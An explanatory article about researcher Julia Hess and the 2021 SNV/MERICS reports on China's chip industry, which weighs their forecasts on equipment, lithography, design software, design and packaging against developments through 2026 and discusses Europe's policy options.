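# Julia Hess and the SNV and interface reports on China's chip industry and Europe's response

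## Julia Hess, the reports and their method

Julia Christina Hess is a policy researcher who leads the work on semiconductors at interface, a Berlin technology think tank called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) until 2024. In 2021 SNV and the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) published two reports on China's chip industry. The first set out what Chinese firms could and could not do, and the second advised European governments on how to respond. Hess helped prepare both reports but is not an author of either. She is an author of the series of papers that followed, on how governments can keep track of the world's chip supply.

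Semiconductors, or chips, are the electronic circuits inside phones, cars, weapons and almost every other electrical device. In *Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context*, Lee and Kleinhans (2021) describe how a typical chip is produced. Engineers in the United States design it, a factory in Taiwan makes it with Japanese and German chemicals and Dutch machines, and a plant in China assembles and packages it. All the steps and supplies needed to make a chip, spread over many firms and countries, are called a value chain.

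Around 2020 the arrangement became a political problem. A chip shortage forced most European carmakers to stop production temporarily (Kleinhans and Lee, 2021, *China's rise in semiconductors and Europe*). Meanwhile, the US government was cutting off Chinese companies, including the telecoms firm Huawei, from technology they needed. By late 2021 the European Commission was working on a Chips Act.

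### Who wrote what

Hess studied media culture and sociology in Cologne, took a master's degree in social and business communication in Berlin and did press work for scientific and cultural institutions, according to *Julia Hess*, an older staff profile from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. She joined the think tank in 2019 and first worked on AI and foreign policy. She now leads its Global Chip Dynamics programme and has presented her work to the European Parliament's industry committee, according to *Julia Christina Hess*, her current profile at interface.

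John Lee and Jan-Peter Kleinhans wrote the mapping report of June 2021 and, with their names in the other order, the recommendations of December 2021. In both they thank Hess for help with preparing the report, alongside two MERICS colleagues in June and one in December. The forecasts about China and the advice to Europe therefore belong to Lee and Kleinhans, not to Hess. The German Federal Foreign Office funded the project, and both reports state that the views are not necessarily the ministry's. Kleinhans has since left the think tank.

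The first works credited to Hess are a study of who does chip research and a paper on the chip shortages, both from 2021 by the dates in interface's *Our Analyses, Policy Briefs and other Publications*. Between June and September 2022, she and Kleinhans published three briefs on governments' role in the value chain, the first also with Wiebke Denkena. In *Who is funding the chips of the future* (2023), Hess, Denkena and colleagues tracked investment in start-ups. Kleinhans, Hess and Laurenz Hemmen updated the 2021 research study in interface's *Who is developing the chips of the future?* (2023), subtitled "RELOADED". In *Chip Diplomacy* (2023), Hess and Kleinhans compared governments' technology partnerships. Her later publications deal with greenhouse gas emissions from chip factories and with the EU's planned "AI gigafactories".

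The 2023 papers contain some findings on China but no general assessment. For the research study, interface's team counted 17,518 papers invited to three leading chip conferences between 1995 and 2022. China's contribution rose from zero to 86 papers in 2022, when the EU had 90. Companies contributed to less than a fifth of China's papers over the whole period, so the rise came mostly from universities. The team acknowledges that conference papers are a rough proxy, since patents and investment would have to count too. In the start-up study, Hess, Kleinhans and their co-authors found that Chinese investors made 95% of their deals with Chinese start-ups, while American investors made 67% of theirs at home. Hess and Kleinhans also concluded from more than 150 government documents that moving production away from China was a key motive for US partnerships.

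Since then Hess has mostly published on other questions. interface lists seven of her articles and media items from June 2024 to July 2025, and none has China's chip industry in its title. The closest is a German public radio feature of 2 July 2025, *Europas Traum von der digitalen Souveränität* ("Europe's dream of digital sovereignty"), in which she spoke about international partnerships and about strengthening Europe's role in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light (Hess 2025). She leads interface's *Global Chip Dynamics* programme, whose guiding questions still include China's push for self-reliance, but its events in May 2026 were about AI infrastructure and its environmental costs.

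### One chip, eight production steps

Lee and Kleinhans divide the value chain into eight production steps. Three are processes that every chip goes through: design, fabrication, and assembly, test and packaging. The other five are inputs to those processes: design software, intellectual property, equipment, chemicals and wafers.

Designers must first choose a factory and one of its process nodes. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The factory gives the designers a design kit for that node. To move a chip from the 5nm node of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to Samsung's 5nm node, they would have to redo most of the work, so the choice commits them for a long time.

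Designers draw and check the chip with electronic design automation (EDA), highly specialised software without which nobody can realistically develop a modern chip. They also license ready-made blocks, from a simple USB interface to a complete processor core. These blocks are the "intellectual property" in the list of inputs. The most important is the instruction set architecture, which defines the basic design of a processor. Programs written for one architecture need adapting before they run on another, so even a good new architecture fails if programmers take no interest in it. Essentially all phones use the architecture of the British firm Arm.

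Chip designers send their design to the factory, or "fab", as a file. The fab builds the chips on a wafer, a very flat disc that a supplier has cut from a single crystal of silicon. The raw silicon is 99.999999999% pure. Fabrication, which the industry calls the front-end, can take more than 1,000 operations, around 50 types of machine and up to 400 chemicals and materials. To make one layer of the circuit, machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the pattern onto it through a mask. Other machines then etch, deposit, clean and measure, and the cycle repeats for the next layer.

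Whether the fab makes money depends on its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, and its utilisation, the share of the time that the machines are running. Utilisation has to be very high because a fab at the newest nodes cost around $20 billion in 2021, four fifths of it for equipment.

In the last stage, the back-end, a plant cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and encloses each in a package. This has historically been the low-cost stage, with simpler machines, less demanding chemicals and more manual labour. Advanced packaging is changing that. It joins or stacks several chips in one package to improve performance, and it ties the back-end more closely to design and fabrication.

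The inputs also differ in how quickly their loss would have an effect. A fab buys machines when it builds or upgrades, so a break in deliveries does not stop production the next day, but it uses wafers and chemicals constantly. Fires and shipping accidents don't destroy design software, but designers at the newest nodes need continual updates from the vendor.

### Nine criteria and no weights

Lee and Kleinhans ask the same questions about each of the eight steps. What does the step do, and how does it relate to the rest of the chain? Who dominates the market? How hard would it be for a new company to enter profitably? What has the Chinese government done to reduce dependence on foreigners at that step, and has it worked? How competitive are Chinese firms, and how likely are they to catch up with the leaders within five to ten years? The evidence is largely Chinese policy documents, market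 estimates and press reports, and three outside specialists commented on drafts.

Lee and Kleinhans answer the catch-up question with forecasts for a window that starts in 2026. They use phrases such as "highly likely" and "nearly impossible" rather than percentages, so readers can check whether events went as they expected, but not whether their level of confidence was right.

After these questions comes an assessment of why the step matters to a state. It has three dimensions, each with three criteria.

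| Dimension | Criterion | Meaning | Illustration from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Revenue capture | The financial returns that come with a dominant market share | Design accounts for about 50% of the value added, the back-end for 6% |
| | Barriers to entry | How hard it is for a newcomer to get established | High for the newest fabs, low for chip design |
| | Spillover benefits | How far strength in this step stimulates other steps or industries | Good domestic machines would help domestic fabs |
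| National security | Espionage risk | The scope for tampering with the step in order to spy or sabotage | Compromising a chip is much easier in the back-end than in design |
| | Military utility | The value of the step to the armed forces | Design counts for more than packaging in building a fighter aircraft |
| | Chokepoint | The scope for using a dominant share against countries that lack the capability | Japan restricted exports of key chemicals to South Korea in 2019 |
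| Resilience | Concentrated point of failure | The risk that one disaster, pandemic or political act disrupts the whole chain | Only Taiwan and South Korea had fabs at the newest nodes |
| | Spillover damage | How far a disruption spreads to other steps and industries | Car factories stood still for want of chips |
| | Replicability | What happens if governments try to build up the step elsewhere | More diversity of supply, at the risk of waste and slower innovation |

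National security and resilience are separate concerns, although both are about dependence on a handful of suppliers. The national security concern is that one government can use a chokepoint against another, while the resilience concern is that an event such as a fire or an earthquake can disrupt supply and hurt every country that buys chips.

Lee and Kleinhans then grade each step on each criterion as low, moderate, substantial or high. These grades are judgements, and Lee and Kleinhans describe no formula for turning, say, a market share into "substantial". The grades are meant to hold for every country, so barriers to entry in design are low for a firm from anywhere. But governments can draw different conclusions from the same grade. The military usefulness of chip design is a reason for Beijing to promote it in China and for Washington to hold it back there.

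Manufacturing equipment best shows what the method can do. On commercial grounds, a newcomer should stay away, because revenue capture is relatively low and the barriers to entry are substantial. Equipment makers typically spend 11–16% of their revenue on research and have worked with the same fabs for decades. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Someone who looked only at the competitiveness criteria might well predict that China would invest elsewhere.

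The chokepoint criterion leads to the opposite prediction. A few firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands control many of the machine types that a fab needs, so their governments can hold back Chinese fabs by refusing export licences. Washington had already used this power against Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The barriers that deter investors also make the chokepoint effective, because they stop China from quickly building substitutes. Lee and Kleinhans therefore expected Beijing to keep supporting domestic equipment makers "precisely because of" the barriers. This support would also have spillover benefits, because Chinese fabs could buy machines that no foreign government can withhold. Resilience matters little here because fabs buy machines only occasionally.

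That improves on ranking industries by profit alone. It explains what a government will want, but a policymaker also has to decide what to do when those goals conflict. Lee and Kleinhans write that priorities and trade-offs are "for the reader to decide".

The problem is easy to see with ASML. China became the largest market for chipmaking equipment in 2020, so a European government would want the company to sell there on competitiveness grounds. It might also want to stop the sales on security grounds, and the report predicted that Washington would press for this. A minister using the nine criteria would learn that both considerations are serious, but not how much lost revenue a year's delay to Chinese chipmaking is worth. An economics ministry and a defence ministry could therefore discuss the same table and each keep its original position.

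Leaving the weights out is defensible because how much prosperity to give up for security is a political choice, and two think-tank researchers have no special authority to make it for the EU's member states. The separate criteria also make it harder to pass off one kind of argument as another. For instance, Lee and Kleinhans conclude that governments' pushes for domestic fabs have no commercial motive, so anyone who promotes such a fab as good business would have to justify that claim.

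Six months later, they did weigh things up in practice. Kleinhans and Lee recommended that Europe concentrate on chip design, the back-end and continuous mapping of the value chain, although mapping is not a production step. They justified these choices on grounds of competitiveness, security and resilience. They also chose these areas for a reason outside the nine criteria, because the areas were being neglected in a European debate focused on subsidies for fabs.

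## China's chip factories, materials, equipment and design software

The 2021 reports describe a phase of Chinese policy that began in 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Integrated Circuit Industry Development Outline. The Outline set targets for design, fabrication, packaging, equipment and materials. Chinese firms were to mass-produce chips at 32/28nm by 2015 and at 16/14nm by 2020. The Outline also set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to pay for this.

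### State money and self-sufficiency

The Big Fund is what China calls a "government guidance fund". It works like a private equity fund, in which partners put in capital and a manager uses it to buy stakes in companies. But state bodies supply the core of the money and influence the choice of companies, hoping that private and foreign investors will join. Lee and Kleinhans found, however, that most of the Big Fund's shareholders were state-owned enterprises and other guidance funds. They suggest that such funds may also help Beijing avoid the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s limits on direct subsidies. The US government named the Big Fund in a 2018 WTO complaint.

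Phase I closed in 2019 after raising RMB 138.7 billion, more than $20 billion. Its managers put almost half into fabrication, about 15% into equipment and materials, and less than 1% into design software. Phase II followed in October 2019 with RMB 204 billion of registered capital. International media sometimes added a further RMB 1 trillion, which the state hoped other investors would contribute but nobody had guaranteed. Phase III should bring more than $47 billion. Chinese analysts expect equipment, particularly lithography, to remain a priority, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

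The early results were poor given the money spent. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for domestic production to cover 40% of the country's chip consumption by 2020 and 70% by 2025. In 2020, factories in China covered about 16%. Foreign and Taiwanese companies made roughly two thirds of that, so Chinese-owned firms supplied about 5% of the chips China used. Lee and Kleinhans cited a forecast that this 16% share would rise by 3.5 percentage points by 2025.

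Chinese factories made 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion in 2015, according to *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade* (Wang, 2026). This total counts a simple power switch the same as an AI processor, so it is a poor measure of self-sufficiency. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) gives a forecast of 66% self-sufficiency in advanced nodes by 2035. Even if that forecast comes true, China's self-sufficiency in advanced chips would still be below the level Beijing had planned for all chips in 2025.

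Lee and Kleinhans thought the money was probably a net benefit, because lack of capital had long held Chinese firms back, but they expected a lot of waste. Their example was HSMC, a company in Wuhan whose "7nm" factory project collapsed amid fraud and embezzlement. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and the heads of three other leading firms called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). They wanted the state to merge the toolmakers.

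### Mature nodes

In 2021 Chinese fabs were strong at mature nodes, the older processes used to make chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines. SMIC was the only Chinese firm with a 14nm process, but it earned more than 90% of its revenue from chips at 40nm and above. Its nearest Chinese rival, Hua Hong, had no process more advanced than 28nm. TSMC in Taiwan earned nearly half its revenue from chips at 7nm and 5nm.

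Chinese firms were planning about $160 billion of new fabs over five to seven years, mostly for mature nodes. Lee and Kleinhans concluded that China's share of this market would "almost certainly" keep rising. They were less sure that this growth would be profitable, because they thought only fabs at the newest nodes had high margins.

In the first half of 2026, China's contract chipmakers filled their mature-node fabs, raised prices and made money, mostly by selling to Chinese customers (Hsiao 2026, *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*). Hsiao adds that this success does nothing to close the gaps in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the newest nodes.

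### Minerals, photoresists and wafers

China dominates the mining and refining of many raw minerals. Of the 17 rare earth elements, it led the world in extracting nine and refining 14, and it supplied 80% of the world's tungsten. But it was weak in the extremely pure photoresists, gases and wafers that fabs buy.

Photoresist shows why that is hard to change. Suppliers tune each resist to one fab's process and often keep the recipe as a trade secret. A fab tests a new supplier at length and then tends to stay with it, because switching to save a little on chemicals would risk whole batches of chips. In 2020 one Chinese firm had an argon fluoride (ArF) resist that passed tests for 50nm processes, and another promised large-scale production for 45–28nm within three years. Lee and Kleinhans still thought Chinese suppliers were unlikely to break into the high-performance segment within ten years.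 Five years on, Chinese suppliers hold less than 1% of the market for the resist used in immersion lithography, according to James (2026) in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

The economics of silicon wafers are similar. Large wafers make up only about 5% of a fab's operating costs, but their quality affects how many chips work, so fabs have little reason to switch suppliers for a discount. By one estimate, the Chinese state was paying about 20% of the price of raw wafers that Chinese firms bought. Lee and Kleinhans expected Chinese producers to remain limited to lower-end products and domestic customers. They thought China had better prospects in silicon carbide and gallium nitride wafers, which handle high voltages and heat, because it has a huge market for electric cars and power electronics.

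They thought China unlikely to exploit its dominance in minerals to benefit its own materials industry, because of the "international blowback", although they did not rule it out if relations got worse. Relations did get worse, and the forecast has held up poorly. In August 2023 Beijing began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It added antimony in 2024, and that December it banned exports of all three to the United States. In April 2025 it extended licensing to seven rare earths. It issued much wider rules in October 2025, then suspended them and the December 2024 ban for a year as part of a truce with Washington.

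On a generous, literal reading, the forecast may still be correct, because Beijing used the controls mainly to retaliate against US restrictions and not to favour Chinese makers of resists or wafers. But the forecast was based on the assumption that fear of the reaction would hold Beijing back, and it did not. The report's own chokepoint criterion supported the opposite forecast, since a government that suffers from other countries' chokepoints has strong reason to use the ones it holds.

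### Equipment

China's chip industry was weakest in manufacturing equipment in 2021, when domestic toolmakers met less than 8% of its demand. Yet the official roadmap for Made in China 2025 had set a target for Chinese machines to reach 50% by 2020, both in 90–32nm process equipment and in 90nm lithography, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

A Chinese fab that relied on foreign machines was exposed to export controls, but replacing them with inferior Chinese ones meant lower yields and more idle time, which would make it uncompetitive even at mature nodes. Chinese toolmakers therefore lacked customers to learn from. US export controls eased this problem by making the supply of foreign machines unreliable, so a domestic supplier that could deliver became attractive even if its machine was worse. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required at least half of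 the equipment for new fab capacity to come from domestic suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware.

Estimates of the progress since then differ a good deal, partly because they measure different things:

| What is measured | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of spending on front-end machines in China | 10% (2021) | 21% |
| Chinese share of machines installed in China's fabs | about 25% (2024) | about 35% |
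| Chinese share of the world market for etching and cleaning machines | under 2% (2019) | 10.2% |
| Chinese share of the world market for lithography machines | under 2% (2019) | 0.2% |

The spending figures come from the research firm MIR. Nikkei reported them, and 芯智讯 summarised that report in Chinese in *国产化率四年翻倍* (2026) ("Localisation rate doubles in four years"). The share of installed machines comes from Wang's *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (2026). A natural explanation for the gap between the two is that the machines China still imports are the expensive ones. The world market figures for 2019 come from Lee and Kleinhans, and those for 2025 come from Dohmen and Feldgoise's *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026).

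Lee and Kleinhans expected Chinese toolmakers to catch up sooner in the back end, where machines are simpler, than in the front end. The evidence is mixed. Within China, domestic machines' share of back-end spending rose from 19% to 36% between 2021 and 2025, a larger gain in percentage points than in the front end. But Dohmen and Feldgoise found that in 2025 Chinese firms gained world market share in fabrication tools and lost it in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools.

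They also called it "nearly impossible" for China to do without American machines this decade, and that still looks right. The three largest US toolmakers earned $19 billion in revenue in China in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*. Direct shipments from the United States fell by 34% to about $2 billion, but the companies delivered from Singapore and Malaysia instead. YMTC, a Chinese memory maker that had spent years looking to replace its US suppliers, now aims for 70% domestic tools. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that it still depends on foreign machines for its advanced memory.

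### Lithography

Lithography is the exception to this progress. In 2021 the only notable Chinese supplier, the state-backed SMEE, had reached mass production only at 90nm and hoped to sell a 28nm machine by the end of that year. SMEE announced such a machine in 2023, but no fab has used it.

Immersion machines, the best of the older DUV type, shine deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of liquid, which sharpens the pattern on the wafer. EUV machines use light of a far shorter wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so its whole path has to be in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. Producing enough of it is also difficult, and if the source is weak, exposures take so long that the machine processes too few wafers an hour to earn back its price.

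Export controls have always prevented ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, from selling them to China. The Dutch government began to require licences for ASML's better immersion machines in September 2023, a year after Washington tightened its own rules on chipmaking equipment. The ban on immersion machines applied only to particular Chinese companies, and in 2024 ASML sold most of its immersion systems to China, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. China's share of ASML's system sales has fallen from 41% in 2024 to 20% in 2026.

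Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned Chinese company that absorbed engineers from SMEE and from a start-up linked to Huawei, has delivered its first five immersion machines to fabs for testing, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). It plans about 20 for 2027, while ASML ships about 130 a year. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody has published the Chinese machine's speed or its overlay, which is how accurately it aligns each exposure with the last. The Financial Times compared an earlier version to an ASML model from 2008.

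Many critical parts still come from Japan, and delays there limited production in 2026. This fits the June 2021 report's prediction that Chinese toolmakers would increasingly buy foreign components instead of complete foreign machines. It also means that export controls on components could still stop Chinese lithography.

A Chinese EUV machine is further off. A prototype in Shenzhen has produced EUV light since early 2025 but has not exposed a wafer. Beijing wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts three to five years from mass production. A university group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, compared with about 600 watts for ASML's sources. Lee and Kleinhans wrote in 2021 that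 a working Chinese EUV machine was "many years away", and five years later it still is.

### Chips at 7nm without EUV

Lee and Kleinhans expected the lack of EUV to "severely" constrain SMIC's prospects of selling 7nm chips, but SMIC sold Huawei the 7nm processor for a phone launched in 2023. SMIC has since moved to a newer process, N+3, for Huawei's Kirin 9030.

It does this by multipatterning. When an immersion machine cannot print lines close enough together in one exposure, engineers split the pattern over several masks and print them one after another, with etching in between. Each extra pass takes machine time and may misalign the layers, so costs rise and yields tend to fall. The method was already known in 2021, as TSMC had used it to make its first 7nm chips without EUV in 2018. One passage in the June report plainly overstates the need for EUV by describing it as critical for commercial-scale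 production below 14nm.

The word "constrain" has proved more accurate. SMIC reached the market about five years after TSMC, the lag that Lee and Kleinhans had cited, and every advanced chip that China makes still depends on ASML machines already in its fabs. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would forbid anyone to service those machines for five Chinese chipmakers and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to do the same. Chinese fabs are preparing by hiring third-party engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. Cutting off the newest machines is a weaker measure than it looked as long as the previous generation remains available.

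Their broader forecast was that China would find it "nearly impossible" to compete with the leading fabs within ten years, by 2031. The forecast is holding at the halfway point, and TSMC now makes 2nm chips. But it relied heavily on lithography. Yu (2026) argues in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* that multipatterning, better packaging and a government willing to pay for low yields could give China enough good chips for its own needs well before it has an EUV machine. Competing with TSMC for Apple's orders would be harder, because the cost of each chip matters there.

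### Design software

The other serious gap was electronic design automation (EDA) software. Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor held about 90% of China's market in late 2020. All three were American firms, though Siemens of Germany had bought Mentor. Only one Chinese vendor, Huada Empyrean, offered tools for a complete design, and only for analogue chips.

Money alone could not quickly close China's gap in chip design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA). EDA vendors spend more than 30% of their revenue on research and need years of close work with fabs, because their software has to model the fabs' newest processes. Designers are also reluctant to switch from the tools they know. China had few specialists too. In 2018 Empyrean counted about 1,500 people developing EDA in the country, only 300 of them for Chinese organisations, while Synopsys alone had about 5,000. Widespread piracy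 also hurt domestic vendors, who had to compete with free copies of the best products. The 2014 Outline did not mention EDA.

Lee and Kleinhans thought it highly likely that Washington would keep using EDA as a chokepoint. It did so in May 2025, when it told the three vendors to obtain licences for sales to China, but it dropped the requirement in July during trade talks. The episode gave Chinese designers a strong reason to try domestic tools. But Lee and Kleinhans doubted that Chinese vendors could serve the newest nodes even with plenty of money and a protected market, and they warned that guaranteed orders might weaken the vendors' incentive to catch up. Beijing is redirecting Big Fund money towards EDA as well as lithography, which suggests it does not consider the gap closed.

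### More capacity, and who gets it

China's new fabs create a dilemma for Europe. Kleinhans and Lee wrote in December 2021 that more fabrication capacity in China would make the world's supply more resilient when demand surges, as it did in 2020 and 2021, but would also make Europe depend on a country that the EU officially calls a "systemic rival".

The first half of this trade-off is weaker than it sounds because Chinese chip factories can put domestic customers before foreign ones. Their own report notes that the authorities reportedly told factories to do so when China rationed electricity in late 2021. Something similar can happen without a state order. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, reports that SMIC's Chinese customers increased their demand faster than its other customers in the third quarter of 2026, and the company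 shifted capacity to them. China accounted for 90.8% of its revenue. A European carmaker benefits from such a fab mostly indirectly, when Chinese buyers stop competing with it for chips made elsewhere.

Debate in Western capitals has focused more on "overcapacity" than on shortages. The fear is that subsidised Chinese fabs will flood the market with cheap mature-node chips and drive other producers out of business, as Chinese suppliers rapidly displaced European ones in the solar industry. Lee and Kleinhans also drew the solar comparison, but for chemicals rather than chips. A 2025 brief for the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (UI) reported that Washington had set aside $10 billion of its chip subsidies for mature nodes and was considering further steps against Chinese producers. In Europe, some observers called for a revision of the Chips Act, which had concentrated on advanced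 chips.

The figures for 2026 do not look like a glut. SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter while still adding to it, and its gross margin rose to 29.9%, from 22.0% a year earlier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) calculated in *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引* (2026) that SMIC's average revenue per wafer rose by about 11%. Part of that rise came from a shift to more valuable chips, so it overstates the increase in prices. Still, a company with too many factories would normally have idle machines and falling prices.

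This does not prove that the worry was baseless, partly because the boom is uneven. SMIC's managers expect supply to stay tight in 2027, with firm prices for car chips and for the power and memory chips used with AI processors, but they see no basis for raising prices on chips for phones and cheaper consumer goods, according to Everbright Securities analysts 付 and 王 (2026) in *中芯国际2026年三季度业绩点评*. If spending on AI fell, the same fabs could have to accept very low prices to find customers. Depreciation made up about 42% of SMIC's cost of sales, and a company with such high fixed costs will usually cut prices before it stops its machines.

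A fab can run at full capacity and still have an unfair cost advantage. High utilisation shows that buyers want the chips, but it doesn't show that an unsubsidised competitor could sell them at the same price. The US industry association estimated that building and running a new fab for ten years cost 37–50% more in the United States than in China, and that government support explained 40–70% of such differences.

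Europe's problem therefore looks more like dependence than overcapacity, at least for now, and the two call for different remedies. Tariffs are a natural response to a glut, but they would not help a carmaker in the next shortage, when Chinese fabs are full and the alternative supplier has already closed.

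## Chip design and packaging: China's position and the advice to Europe

Kleinhans and Lee argued in December 2021 that a new fab in Europe would not by itself make Europe less dependent on China, because the fab would need designers to send it orders and a back-end plant to package its wafers. Europe had few young design firms and very little packaging capacity, while China was growing in both fields. Kleinhans and Lee advised governments to put some of their chip money into design and packaging.

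### Chip design

Design adds about half of a chip's value, roughly twice as much as fabrication. In June 2021 Lee and Kleinhans wrote that American firms held 64% of the design market, Taiwanese firms 18%, Chinese firms 15% and European firms about 1%. The last figure makes Europe look weaker than it is, because it leaves out companies that both design and manufacture chips, including Europe's three big chipmakers, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics.

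China's growth in chip design came largely from companies whose main business isn't selling chips. General-purpose processors are poorly suited to tasks such as machine learning, so big users increasingly want chips designed for one particular job. Internet companies know what that job is, have the money to pay designers and will buy the chips themselves. By 2021 Alibaba had designed a processor for its cloud service, Tencent a chip for converting video, and Baidu one for AI. Phone makers and even home appliance makers were setting up design teams or investing in start-ups. Car chips were another large market, with Chinese brands expected, by one estimate, to offer some automated driving in 75% of their vehicles by 2030.

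Beijing encouraged this. The 2014 Outline aimed to use demand for Chinese-designed chips to develop the country's chip factories. Lee and Kleinhans contrast this success with design software, where the state had promoted supply for decades with few customers and few results.

Most Chinese designs were still for the middle or lower end of the market. In 2019, some 500 Chinese design firms together earned less than 70% of the revenue of Qualcomm, an American company. But by one estimate, ten or twelve Chinese firms could design at 5nm by 2021, whereas five years earlier only Huawei had cutting-edge designs. Lee and Kleinhans thought design was probably the step where China had its best chance of competing at the technological frontier within the decade.

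That forecast depends on somebody being willing and able to make the chips. In 2021 TSMC and Samsung still served Chinese customers that the US government had not individually blacklisted, and Kleinhans and Lee noted that wider US measures could change this. Blacklisting HiSilicon, Huawei's design arm, had achieved little, because other Chinese firms appeared to gain most of the revenue and skilled staff it lost. Restrictions on fabrication are harder to get around. Huawei now has to rely on SMIC, so a Chinese team may be able to design a better chip than any Chinese fab can make.

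The commercial danger to Europe starts in the Chinese market, where Chinese carmakers and phone companies have reason to prefer local chip designers because foreign export controls are less likely to interrupt the work. Companies with good chip teams can also move into new industries, as Chinese electronics firms were doing with cars. There is also a military concern, because China's armed forces use domestic chips in supercomputers that simulate missile trajectories.

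### Start-ups, tools and RISC-V

Kleinhans and Lee wanted the EU to fund chip start-ups faster and with less paperwork. They proposed a separate stream for chips in the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which funds young companies, and easier access to the EU's larger subsidy programmes. Small and medium-sized firms had made up less than a quarter of the companies in one of those programmes. They also wanted research institutes to charge their spin-offs less to license inventions. High fees earn an institute more but make the start-up less attractive to investors.

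Start-ups also need cheaper tools. Chip design is far more complex and expensive than writing software because each chip must be designed for a particular fab's process. Many European start-ups rely on universities and institutes, through schemes such as EUROPRACTICE, for discounted design software and access to fabs. Kleinhans and Lee wanted governments to invest in this kind of shared infrastructure.

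Their third proposal was RISC-V, an instruction set architecture that anyone can use without buying a licence from Arm or Intel. It was attractive in 2021 partly because Nvidia was trying to buy Arm, which would have given a competitor control of the designs that most chip firms license. Nvidia gave up the purchase in early 2022, but the wish to avoid depending on a single owner remains. Kleinhans and Lee asked for research money, more coordination between countries, and alliances to develop RISC-V for industries such as cars. In March 2025 the EU and several member states started DARE, a €240 million project to develop RISC-V processors for European supercomputers.

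RISC-V does not give Europe an advantage over China, because China can use it just as freely. In 2021, more than half of the RISC-V association's board had links to Chinese companies and institutes, and the association had moved from the United States to Switzerland to avoid American export controls. The architecture is free, but a designer still has to license design software and pay a fab.

The larger weakness in the advice is that most of the proposals would give start-ups money and tools but not buyers, even though Kleinhans and Lee attribute China's rise to its customers. They also acknowledge that Europe lacks big phone and consumer electronics companies and that its carmakers were slow to invest in chip design. The exception among their proposals is the idea of RISC-V alliances for particular industries, which could bring carmakers in early enough to shape a chip and then order it.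 Without something like that, Europe might end up paying for good design firms whose main customers are elsewhere.

### How China gained ground in packaging

China's share of the world's assembly, test and packaging business rose from 5% in 2012 to 20% in 2019. Lee and Kleinhans attribute much of the increase to acquisitions. In 2015 the Big Fund helped JCET, a state-backed Chinese firm, buy the world's fourth-largest packaging company, based in Singapore, for $780 million. A year later the fund supported a joint venture that gave another Chinese firm, Tongfu, access to the American chip designer AMD's plants in China and Malaysia and to more advanced techniques. Soon, three of the world's six largest packaging firms were Chinese.

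Foreign governments had started to block such purchases by then. Taiwan stopped Tsinghua Unigroup from buying stakes in its second-, third- and fourth-largest packaging firms. Lee and Kleinhans did not expect China to keep growing through purchases abroad. Chinese firms also had narrow margins and depended on foreign customers. Tongfu earned about half its revenue from American customers.

More than 60% of the world's packaging capacity, including Western-owned plants, was in Taiwan and China. Europe had less than 5%, but it was much stronger in research and equipment. Institutes such as imec in Belgium and Fraunhofer in Germany had long experience with advanced packaging, and European suppliers such as BESI were among the leaders in packaging equipment.

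Beijing became more interested in packaging because advanced packaging can partly make up for the lack of newer process nodes. But advanced packaging brought in only about 20% of the leading Chinese packaging firms' revenue in 2019, and TSMC was ahead. Lee and Kleinhans saw a risk for China that business could move from packaging firms to companies like TSMC as packaging comes to depend more on capital and know-how and less on cheap labour.

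### The tampering argument

Kleinhans and Lee based their case for European packaging largely on security. An attacker can try to sabotage or spy on a computer by building a "kill switch" or backdoor into one of its chips. This takes far more effort than attacking the software, but the change is permanent and very hard to find. It is difficult to do at the design stage or in the fab, but takes less skill, time and money in a back-end plant.

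Armies and government agencies have to buy some commercial chips, so they will sometimes use factories they do not fully trust. One precaution is "split manufacturing", in which an untrusted fab makes the wafers and a trusted plant packages them. The reverse arrangement is much less useful. If a new fab in Germany sends its wafers to China for packaging, the stage where tampering is easiest still takes place in China, so subsidizing the fab does not reduce that risk.

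The reasoning is coherent, but it shows only that an opportunity exists, and the evidence that anyone has taken it is poor. The best-known example Kleinhans and Lee give is a pair of Bloomberg stories, from 2018 and 2021, which claimed that server circuit boards from China carried an extra chip that sent data back there. Kleinhans and Lee note that the American companies involved denied the stories and that many experts criticised them. Even if the stories were true, somebody would have added the chip to a finished circuit board, after the packaging stage.

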